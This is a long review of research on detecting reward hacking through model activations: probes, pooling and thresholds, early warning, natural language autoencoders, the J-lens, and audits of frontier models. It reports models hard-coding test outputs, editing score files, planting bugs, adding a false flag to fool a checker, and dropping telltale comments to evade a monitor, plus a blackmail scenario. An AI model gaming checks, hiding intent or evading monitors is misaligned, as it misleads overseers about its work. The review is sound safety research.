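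The difference in means weights each number by the gap between its two averages, however much the number varies. A logistic probe can give a large weight to a small gap if the gap is consistent. This often makes the probe more accurate on data like its training data, but it can also make the probe rely on a small, consistent quirk of the examples, such as a judge's tendency to label longer sentences as hacks.

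An accurate probe may detect only a by-product of hacking. Similarly, a direction that changes behaviour may be a poor classifier, and *Activation Flow* (2026) cites earlier findings of this for steering vectors.

A probe can also take its input from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation from a long list of learned directions while using only a few at a time. The amount of each direction used is called a feature, and most features are zero for any given token. A person can examine each feature the probe uses by reading the texts where that feature is active. If a probe for hacking relies mainly on a feature that is active on any mention of unit tests, those texts will show the problem. But the rebuilt activation is only approximate, and the information about hacking may be lost or spread over many features. For steering, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input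 Optimisation* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as harder to evaluate and without a clear advantage in comparable settings.

### Combining token scores

A response can contain thousands of tokens, each with its own score, but the monitor usually needs one score for the whole response. Combining the token scores, or the activations behind them, is called pooling. The simplest method is averaging, and another is using only the last token.

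Wong and colleagues tried both averaging and last-token readings with logistic probes and found the probes highly sensitive to response length. As responses grew longer during training, models easily evaded them. For example, if a hack takes up 20 tokens that each score 5 and all other tokens score 0, the average is 1 in a 100-token response but only 0.1 in a 1,000-token response. A last-token reading has a different weakness, because a long explanation after the hack puts the last token far from it.

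Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer responses. If each honest token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the threshold, an honest response of 100 tokens triggers a false alarm about 10% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 63% of the time. The maximum may still work better than the average for detecting hacking. Meek and colleagues noticed that scores along their direction were especially volatile shortly before a hack, and suggested that brief spikes might predict a hack better than a sustained rise.

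Wong and colleagues chose attention pooling, a weighted average in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. Each token gets a relevance value r, and its weight is eʳ divided by the sum of eʳ over all tokens. If relevance equals the token score in the example above, the pooled score is about 4.9 for 100 tokens and 3.8 for 1,000, so length still affects the score, but much less than with a plain average. Their probe also passes each activation through a small neural network before pooling, so it is not strictly linear. Attention pooling reduced the effect of length but did not prevent evasion in general. When Wong and colleagues penalised responses that an attention-pooled probe flagged, most training runs still ended in reward hacking.

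### Setting a threshold

To raise an alarm, a monitor needs a threshold. Wong and colleagues usually set it so that 5% of the non-hacking examples in a validation set would be flagged. The threshold can behave differently on other data. They trained one probe on examples of deception, such as lies and deliberate underperformance, that had nothing to do with their coding task. They set three thresholds on the deception data and then measured the results on coding responses:

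| Threshold | False alarms intended | False alarms on coding | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 0.48 | 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 0.29 | 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

The AUROC is 0.84 in every row because it depends only on how the probe ranks the responses. A developer can't tell from it whether the monitor will catch 13% of hacks or 88%, or how many honest responses it will flag.

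An alarm's value also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose 1% of responses are hacks and the middle threshold performs as it did on coding. Out of 10,000 responses, the monitor would flag 51 of the 100 hacks and about 950 honest responses, so only about one alarm in twenty would be correct. For this reason, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* also reports how many hacks a monitor catches when it may flag only a fixed share of cases. This measure is closer to the situation of a team that can review only, say, 100 rollouts a day.

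### Testing on held-out data

A direction almost always separates the examples that produced it, so researchers test it on other examples. They have to keep related examples together when they split the data, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and attempts at one problem share much of their text. If tokens from one rollout appear in both the training and test data, a probe can do well by recognising the rollout rather than detecting reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues put each programming problem in only one part of their data, and *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* keeps each episode together.

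Choosing the layer and threshold also requires separate data. Meek and colleagues divided their 42 hacked rollouts into 24 for building directions, 8 for choosing the layer and other settings, and 10 for testing. Wong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.983 for a probe trained on their own coding task, but they picked the layer with the highest AUROC on the test examples. This probably inflates the figure only slightly, because they had only five layers to choose from.

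Held-out examples can also be too similar to the ones used to build the direction. Wu and Tang's directions ranked all 20 held-out pairs correctly for each concept. But if those pairs follow the same pattern as the other 60, a direction that only distinguished "so I can" from "so I should" would also rank them correctly.

Besides the deception probe, Wong and colleagues trained one probe on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and another on invented facts. They applied these to a medical chat task, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and to a biography task, where it could earn reward by making up details. The AUROCs were 0.65 and 0.68, compared with 0.91 and 0.92 for probes trained on the tasks themselves. A concept probe may therefore transfer poorly to a particular task even when the concept closely matches the hack.

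Researchers can also change one detail at a time and check whether the score responds to the right one. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues showed their models output from failing tests, followed by a sentence giving the number of failed attempts and how many seconds the tests had taken. The score rose as the number of failures increased from 1 to about 10, then levelled off. Raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect, so the direction was not just responding to larger numbers. However, this test can't distinguish a representation of failure from one of the distress that the stories may also have contained.

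## Can activations reveal a hack before the text does?

A model computes its activations before it chooses each token, so a probe can always read them slightly before that token appears. This helps little if the model is already halfway through a line that hard-codes the expected answers. A probe gives early warning only if it identifies the hack before the model starts writing it, and does so better than a monitor that reads the same unfinished text.

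It is hard to say when a model decides to hack. A transcript shows when the model first edits a test file, but the decision to do so may appear late in the chain of thought or not at all. Most studies therefore measure time relative to the hacking action, or only relative to the end of the response.

### What the text already gives away

Bergen and colleagues (2026) designed a coding task with a planted function named zzz that returns the expected answer. Honest solutions exist and the instructions tell the model to find one itself, so any solution that calls the function is a hack. Each hack can therefore be labeled and timed exactly. In one run that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe, GPT-OSS-20B failed 23 times and then wrote in its reasoning that it might cheat by calling the function. A monitor reading the chain of thought could have raised an alarm before the call, without access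 to activations.

Other hacks are less visible in the written reasoning. According to Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, probes that Bergen and colleagues trained on hacks can catch some hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss. This suggests that activations hold information that is missing from the written reasoning. However, these hacks may still be obvious in the code, where a search for the function's name would usually find them. And even when the text monitor misses a hack, the probe may not have flagged it before the call.

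Chain-of-thought monitors can miss many reward hacks. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on flawed rewards and used other models to check the trained models' reasoning for hacking. The best monitorability score for any model and task was 0.34, where 1 is perfect, and most errors were missed hacks. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the scores by only about 0.1 on average. On a task involving a judge model, the reasoning rarely mentioned the relevant bias, and the stronger monitor found no more hacks than the weak one.

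A text monitor can also read the model's actions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a detector that turns a whole run into one vector and scores it along a hacking direction. To see which actions mattered, the researchers deleted them one at a time and recomputed the score. In hacking runs, about 54% of the total change in score came from actions in the first 20% of the run, where the model typically inspected the program that would check its work. Visible actions can therefore give early signs too, but the detector always had the rest of the finished run, so this test doesn't show how well it would do with only the first fifth.

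### Reading code as the model writes it

Jiang and colleagues tested how early a probe works on coding rollouts from Qwen3-8B. They encouraged the model to hack through prompts, not fine-tuning. The model had up to three turns to make the visible tests pass "by any means necessary". It could edit the tests in one version of the task, while in the other the tests were read-only and the researchers told the model that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success.

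In the read-only version, removing the permission cut the share of rollouts with a shortcut from 22% to 0.9%, so most of those shortcuts were close to following instructions. In the editable version, removing "by any means necessary" did not reduce shortcuts. The model took them in 16.3% of rollouts with the phrase and 19.5% without it.

GPT-5.4 labelled most rollouts from their final files, and simple rules labelled the rest. A human auditor agreed with the labels on 97% of a sample of 305. The main probe gives every token a score from the activations at two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. Jiang and colleagues compared it with an honesty-question probe. This one interrupts the model to ask whether it responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes", and reads the activations at that answer. The table gives AUROCs for comparisons between rollouts on the same problem:

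| Share of final turn written | Editable tests: top-token probe | Editable tests: honesty question | Read-only tests: top-token probe | Read-only tests: honesty question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.904 | 0.623 | 0.517 |
| 25% | 0.896 | 0.907 | 0.716 | 0.599 |
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.914 | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| 75% | 0.950 | 0.879 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| 90% | 0.975 | 0.924 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| 100% | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

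On read-only tests, the top-token probe is not much better than guessing at the 10% mark and becomes more accurate as more code appears. This is consistent with the probe detecting the hack while the model is writing it, since a hard-coded solution has to contain the expected outputs. The modest accuracy at 10% and 25% may reflect a signal that comes before the hack, but we can't tell because nobody marked where in each turn the shortcut began.

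When the tests are editable, the AUROC is high from the start of the final turn. But about half of the rollout is over by then, and the model may already have changed the tests. In that case, the changed tests would be part of the text it is reading, and a program that compares the current tests with the originals could flag the hack just as early.

For detection before the end of the turn, Jiang and colleagues report a comparison only with the honesty-question probe, which also reads activations. They ran the text-based detectors on finished files, where these did about as well as the activations. A classifier using 22 simple features of the code and tests reached 0.985, compared with 0.987 for the top-token probe. Combining these features with the activation scores gave 0.997, so each added some information. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with editable tests, the simple features were clearly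 better, at 0.995 against 0.920.

In 93% of the read-only hacks, a comment in the code named the shortcut, so a probe could do well by responding to words such as "hardcoded". Such words can't fully explain the result, because a closely related probe still separated hacks from honest solutions with an AUROC of 0.980 on solutions that contained none of a list of telltale words. Jiang and colleagues tested 2,132 of these solutions, taken from models they had trained further with reinforcement learning.

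They also tried using a word-based classifier as a penalty during reinforcement learning. The model kept finding shortcuts but mostly stopped commenting on them. Late in training, 339 of 344 shortcuts scored below 0.5 on the classifier, while an activation probe not used in the training flagged 96% of them. But a different text monitor, using seven features that mainly measured whether visible inputs and outputs appeared in the code, would have flagged 89% of the shortcuts, along with 17% of honest solutions. The text still contained evidence of the hacks, but the word-based classifier had relied on comments that the model could easily leave out.

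### Models fine-tuned to hack

Wilhelm and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish versions of a model trained only on hacking examples from ordinary ones. They then tested it on versions of Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B whose fine-tuning data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The examples came from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that game the scoring of otherwise harmless tasks. The probe uses sparse autoencoder features from the last four layers to give each token a probability of hacking. It averages these probabilities over the reasoning, or over the answer if there is no reasoning, and an average of at least 0.5 counts as a hack.

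Wilhelm and colleagues checked these decisions against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, which they treated as the truth. They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught. Without a chain of thought, F1 ranged from 0.760 to 0.946 on the mixed versions. F1 is hard to interpret when hacks are common. If 83% of a version's answers were hacks, calling every answer a hack would give an F1 of about 0.91.

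This design also can't show that activations reveal more than text, because the probe is scored on its agreement with GPT-4o, a text monitor. If the probe caught a hack that GPT-4o missed, it would count as a false alarm.

Wilhelm and colleagues had the models reason for about 64 to 512 tokens before answering and tracked the score as they reasoned. The score started high and fell in Llama, but rose toward the end in Qwen. In Falcon, it rose late in the 5% and 10% versions and was more even in versions with more hacking examples. They conclude that a monitor could often detect hacking well before the final answer.

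The study doesn't include a monitor that reads the chain of thought, which could also have detected a hack before the final answer. It also doesn't mark where the reasoning first turned toward a hack, so Llama's early scores could precede that decision or could just identify the fine-tuned version of the model. Llama and Qwen showed opposite patterns after the same kind of fine-tuning, which suggests that this probe won't yield a general rule about timing.

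### Predicting an agent's next action

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* applies the same probe to agents, which act in several steps and get feedback after each one. The main environment is a modified version of ALFWorld, a game in which the model does household tasks through text commands. The modified version adds commands that let the model choose an easy grader or claim that the task is complete. These commands define an exploit, so the labels don't depend on a judge.

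The timing is clearer here than in the other fine-tuning study. The researchers use activations from the model's reasoning at one step to predict its action at the next. After the reading, the model completes an action and receives the environment's response before it carries out the exploit. It may already have decided on the exploit when the activations are read, but it has not yet acted on that decision.

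For Qwen, activation scores alone predicted exploits at the next step with an AUROC of 0.769. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps caught 68% of the exploits. About 8.5% of the flagged steps came just before an exploit, compared with 2.5% of all steps. For a broader category of bad actions, including invalid ones, the AUROC was only 0.565. It rose to 0.667 when the researchers added the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation, such as its previous action. They didn't compare the probe with a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning.

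These results combine five versions of Qwen, which differed greatly in how often they used exploits:

| Hacking examples in fine-tuning | Mean activation score | Exploit rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version trained entirely on hacking examples had the highest mean score but rarely used an exploit. The version trained on 10% hacking examples had the lowest mean score but used exploits about sixteen times as often as the version trained on none. So a high score doesn't mean that the model is about to use an exploit. The exploit rates are uncertain because they imply about 367 exploits, while the prediction data contain 184. The researchers may have counted some actions twice.

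The differences between versions also make the AUROC of 0.769 weaker evidence. The 50% version accounted for about three quarters of all exploits but only 8% of the steps. Based on the rates in the table, predicting exploits solely from which version was acting would give an AUROC of about 0.90. The activation probe could therefore reach 0.769 by partly detecting which version is acting, without any information about when a given version will hack.

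Results from a single version avoid this problem. Within the 50% version, activation scores reached an AUROC of 0.834 when the model had 32 tokens to reason. This is some evidence that the scores can predict an imminent hack. However, the figure is probably too high, because it is based on 39 exploits and is the best result from several reasoning lengths and sets of inputs. The score also did not rise consistently before risky actions.

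### How far ahead the warning comes

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tests timing more directly than any of this work on reward hacking, though it studies leaked secrets instead. Raghav gave a model a secret, such as an access token, and a rule never to share it. A second model then asked for the secret over up to 20 rounds. The target models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, had not been fine-tuned to leak. They refused in some runs and leaked the secret in others, often after several refusals. Raghav identified leaks by searching the model's output for the exact secret.

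A linear probe read the last token of the prompt at each model call, before the model had written anything in that call. Raghav compared each call only with calls from the same scenario and round, so that a probe couldn't do well by learning that leaks tend to come early. He then trained separate probes to answer questions about different distances from the leak. On scenarios held out from training, the AUROCs were:

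| Question | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Will this call leak the secret? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the next call leak it? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will it leak in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Will it ever leak in this run? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The probe predicted leaks accurately immediately before they happened and much less accurately one call earlier. It was close to chance at predicting whether a run would ever end in a leak. In GPT-OSS-20B, even the accurate predictions came mostly from detecting that the model had just opened the file containing the secret, which usually happens right before a leak. A simple flag for whether the model had opened the file did about as well.

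Raghav also gave text monitors the same information. A commercial model with no training on the task scored 0.76 on Qwen3-32B and 0.40 on GPT-OSS-20B when asked whether the next reply would contain the secret. But a classifier that only counts words, trained on the same labelled calls as the probe, scored 0.93 and 0.86. On a separate set of Qwen3-32B test runs, it scored 0.96 and the probe 0.98, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the probe's advantage over the commercial model therefore came from training on labelled examples rather than from access to activations.

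Researchers studying reward hacking often compare a trained probe with a language model that is prompted but not trained for the task. If the probe does better, the reason may be its training rather than its access to activations. A better test would train both monitors on the same rollouts and cut off their input at the same token, before the first hacking action.

Predicting one call earlier may not reduce accuracy for reward hacking as it did for leaks. A leak can depend on a single persuasive message, while hacks often follow a long struggle with a task. In Qwen3.6-27B, the "task going badly" score detects that struggle several turns before the hack.

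### When most alarms are false

Suppose one rollout in 1,000 contains a hack, and a probe flags 95% of rollouts with hacks and 1% of honest rollouts. Out of 100,000 rollouts, 100 contain hacks, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged rollouts, or 8.7%, contain hacks.

Catching every hack would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. When hacks are this rare, almost all of the improvement must come from fewer false alarms. Still, an alarm that is usually wrong can be useful if a person or a stronger model reviews it. The reviewer would find one hack in about every 12 flagged rollouts, compared with one in 1,000 chosen at random. If each alarm instead stopped the model, the developer would interrupt more than ten honest rollouts for every hack.

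A probe's false-alarm rate can also change with the task. Jiang and colleagues set a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on their main test data, then applied it to rollouts whose prompts no longer encouraged shortcuts. With read-only tests, the top-token probe caught 73% of hacks and flagged only about 0.1% of honest rollouts. With editable tests, it caught 82% of hacks but flagged 3% of honest rollouts. If one in 1,000 rollouts were a hack, about 42% of alarms would be real with read-only tests and under 3% with editable tests.

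Because the probe checks every call in an agent's run, it has many chances to raise a false alarm. In Raghav's test runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 82% of leaking calls, and 24% of its alarms were real. In runs where the model never leaked, it flagged 5.5% of calls, but those runs had a median of 23 calls, and 59% of them contained at least one alarm. When Raghav tightened the threshold so that only about one in 20 runs without a leak would be stopped, the probe caught 26% of the leaking runs in time.

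Requiring a second monitor to agree would help if the two made unrelated mistakes. Raghav tried this with text monitors that read the same input. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking runs at the strict setting, while the probe alone caught 10. A check that uses different information, such as the drafted reply, might do better.

### From one rollout to the model's tendency

These experiments support claims about hacks already under way. The evidence for imminent hacks is more limited, and the best of it concerns leaks just before they happen. Neither kind of result shows that a checkpoint has a latent tendency to hack when its samples contain no hacks, because the studies checked their activation readings only against hacks or leaks in the same runs.

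Jiang and colleagues' results show that a good hack detector can miss a change in the model's tendency to hack. Removing permission to hard-code answers cut the rate of shortcuts on read-only tests from 22% to 0.9%. If the top-token probe tracked how likely the model was to hack under a given prompt, its scores on honest rollouts should have dropped too, but they fell by only 0.15 standard deviations. Someone looking only at those scores would have had little chance of telling which prompt made hacking about 24 times as common.

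The probe was trained only to separate hacked rollouts from honest ones, which did not require it to learn this difference. A different reading of the same activations might capture it. Testing this requires comparing whole models or checkpoints, as Beigi and colleagues do by tracking readings across training rather than within a single rollout.

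## What have audits found inside frontier models that the text left out?

The probes and directions described so far depend on labelled examples, so a researcher must decide what to look for before building them. An auditor examining a new model may have only a transcript of it behaving oddly. In 2026, Anthropic researchers published two methods that describe activations in words without needing labelled examples of hacks. They applied both to transcripts from Anthropic's audits of its own models.

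### Describing an activation and checking the description

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a description of it in up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone. A description that leaves out something important should lead to a worse reconstruction, so the error can guide training without anyone labelling what the activation means.

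Let h be the activation, z the description and ĥ(z) the reconstruction. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as this error falls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure quality as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is an average over activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variance did not survive the round trip.

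This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions stay readable partly because the verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries of text snippets written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. Some early runs without this step degenerated into garbled text. But the step also teaches the verbalizer to write like someone imagining a model's thoughts. As a capable language model, it could guess what is probably going on from a partial activation and describe that guess instead of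 what the activation encodes. Given an activation that encodes a coding task with restrictions, it might add a plausible sentence about a grader.

The descriptions contain invented details. One for a prompt about a rabbit included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions' claims about the input text, and found false claims at a "substantial" rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than specific ones such as quotations, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens compared with those that appeared once. Claims about what the model intends can't be checked against the input text in this way, so their error rate is unknown.

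### Listing the words an activation favours

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations without training a second model. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from the effect of a small change. If one activation at layer ℓ shifts slightly, the activations at the final layer shift too, at the same token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives describes this effect, and the researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

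J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The method multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and then applies the model's own last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to write now or later. Averaging matters because the derivative for a single prompt mixes a general disposition to say a word with the way that prompt uses the word.

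The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the directions linked to words have a similar role in language models. When they suppressed these directions, the models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

The J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, so it could screen large numbers of transcripts. The autoencoder has to generate hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The J-lens is also less likely to invent things, because no model is writing prose. But its output is an unordered list of single tokens, so "fake" may mean that the model is faking something or has noticed that something is fake. Readings from roughly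 the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense either.

Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised behaviour may bypass these directions. A hack that reinforcement learning has rewarded thousands of times could become automatic in this way. The method may also miss accidental early exploits like those in EleutherAI's experiment, so it may work best between these two stages, while the hack still requires reasoning.

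### Models trained to game their scores

Researchers can test such methods on a model whose objective they planted themselves. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which usually score responses in place of human raters when developers train a model on human preferences. Their model is therefore a reward hacker with a very general objective.

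Researchers hid the objective in two stages. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it may add chocolate to a banana bread recipe without explaining why.

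Marks and colleagues tested whether teams could discover the objective, some from the model's outputs alone and others with access to its internals. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier work on this task depended crucially on access to the training data. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to automated auditors. These auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the Oxford documents. The autoencoder's features may therefore have helped mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents.

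Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by training both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic data. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited known reward-model errors. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with the natural language autoencoder and in under 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). In a typical success, it prompted the model into adding chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions from the natural language autoencoder that mentioned known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the behaviours, and it did not reliably raise the success rate.

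The auditor benefited most from training data when it searched the right part. Given only the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the natural language autoencoder added nothing. Given all the training data, it mostly searched the later training stages and did worse, and in that case the autoencoder helped.

Even the better auditor failed in at least 85% of runs without training data. The result also depended on the layer: explanations from autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, so it had indirectly learned about the Oxford documents. It might have received an activation that encoded only an odd use of chocolate and filled in the explanation from what it had already learned. That would still help an auditor, because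 the knowledge came from the audited model, but it would not show that the model's activations encoded reward models while it was writing the recipe.

The J-lens doesn't have this problem, and Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the same kind of model. At the start of the response, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the J-lens's top 25 words, even on arithmetic questions unrelated to the planted preferences. Neither word ever appeared for a baseline model without the objective.

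Gurnee and colleagues also examined four checkpoints of a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to reward hack. The first was a baseline, the second had trained on synthetic documents describing coding hacks, the third had then learned to hack through reinforcement learning, and the fourth had received safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, half of which showed a test for the code to pass, Gurnee and colleagues counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were among the top ten words read from the activations at the start of the response. Such words were almost absent in the baseline but common in the other three checkpoints, even when the user only wanted a function for their own system and the prompt mentioned no tests. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it.

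This result is closer to reading a tendency than anything in the rollout experiments, because it comes from comparing whole checkpoints and the signal appears even on prompts with no test to game. But the signal was already substantial in the second checkpoint, before any reinforcement learning, so training on documents about hacking was enough to produce it. Training on documents could also account for "reward" and "bias" in the hidden-objective model, which was trained on descriptions of reward-model biases as well as trained to exploit them. A useful control would be a model trained on the documents but never trained to act on them.

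Two planted objectives are also a narrow test. *AuditBench* (2026) includes 56 models with hidden behaviours and runs the same investigator agent with different tools to measure what each tool adds.

### Unspoken thoughts about graders

The clearest case from a frontier model comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. The task instructions prohibited macros, but the model used one anyway, then added a variable with no function, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning* quotes the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations, which included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The model's written reasoning mentioned neither a grader nor a trick.

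Such reasoning appeared in "a small number of training episodes", according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki summary of Anthropic's system card (a developer's published report on a model's testing). IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that nearly all the severe incidents in the card involved earlier internal versions of the model.

A reviewer could have caught this violation without reading any activations, because the script contains both the macro and the false claim. The text left out the purpose of the claim. The useless variable is some evidence that the purpose was to mislead a checker, though the model could also have been copying a style of code in which such flags are routine. The verbalizer's description points to deception, but the verbalizer may have inferred this from what the activation encodes about the same code,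 so the description and the variable are not fully independent evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested causation in a much simpler setting with Claude Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always answered with an odd number when the formula was absent, but almost always chose an even one when it was present, and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's descriptions at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

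The edit contained no mention of odd numbers as the right answer, so it probably didn't work just by promoting a particular output. This is good evidence that the representation of reward affected the choice. But the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The J-lens gave similar readings in Gurnee and colleagues' examples from the audit of Opus 4.6. In one session, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another session, the model failed to find a bug and decided to plant one. The lens listed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. These are single transcripts, so they can't show how often the same words come up during honest work.

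Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, covers the question more systematically. Anthropic calls the rates of reasoning about being graded "significant, and not always verbalized", as they were for Claude Opus 4.8. It reports that awareness of a grader differed between groups of coding environments, increased during training and was lower in deployment. Steering against this awareness changed the model's communication patterns in coding environments. This is a causal effect on how the model communicates, but it does not establish an effect on how often the model cheats.

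### Suspecting a test

Anthropic has published more detailed figures on a related state, the suspicion that a conversation is a test. According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, and under 1% in ordinary chats with users.

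The Opus 4.6 percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens per transcript and count the transcript if any description mentions a test. If tokens were independent, a figure of 26% of transcripts would mean that only 0.6% of tokens had such a description, and reading 100 tokens would raise the figure to 45%. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations, as the researchers recommend, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

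The method produced both false positives and false negatives. It flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found less suspicion than the model expressed openly. Its descriptions could omit suspicion even for tokens right next to an explicit statement of it.

Still, the readings changed as expected under three checks. They were higher in evaluations than in ordinary use, rose or fell when the researchers steered the model toward or away from awareness of being tested, and tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. However, Claude models do much of this work, from the descriptions to the judging. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* objects to this in the Opus 4.8 assessment, arguing that evaluators from the same model family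 may agree because they share assumptions.

### From representing a grader to seeking its approval

A model can represent a grader without trying to please it, and in training there really is a grader. Grader awareness in Mythos 5 rises during training and is lower in deployment, which is consistent with the model either getting better at recognising its situation or learning to seek the grader's approval.

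A representation may not be about the model itself. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that its emotion directions respond to any character in the text, including the user and people in stories. Anthropic also found features for faking and hidden struggle that were active while the model discussed its own circumstances. In one example, they clustered around the model's phrase about "performing contentment", so they may only have reflected that wording. A readout that mentions deception is stronger evidence when the nearby text isn't about deception, as with the ordinary coding prompts.

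One way to test for approval-seeking is to change what the grader rewards while keeping the user's request the same. The experiment with odd and even numbers does roughly this. The model's answers followed the reward, and larger rewards produced more even numbers. But the reward formula was in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, so the model could have read it as a statement of what the developer wanted. A larger reward would then look like a stronger instruction. This explanation is much less likely in the macro case, because the instructions were clear and the model broke them, but that case lacks a causal test on the same behaviour.

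Thinking about an evaluator can also make a model behave better. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario and removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180, or about 7%. Based on the first 180 runs alone, the 3/n rule would have put the blackmail rate below about 1.7%.

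Removing "fake" and "sham" could also make it harder for the model to recognise dishonesty, which may explain some of this increase. But if the model was holding back because it suspected a test, an auditor who treated every thought about evaluation as a sign of cheating would mistake a restraint on the behaviour for a sign of it. Removing such thoughts during training could bring out the behaviour the auditor was trying to prevent.

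## Can activations forecast hacking before training produces it?

Anthropic's audits mostly examined models that had already learned the behaviour being audited. A developer in the middle of a reinforcement learning run, with checkpoints that look honest so far, needs to know whether the next hundred steps will produce hacking. Beigi and colleagues have come closest to predicting this from activations.

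### Signals that rise before the hacks

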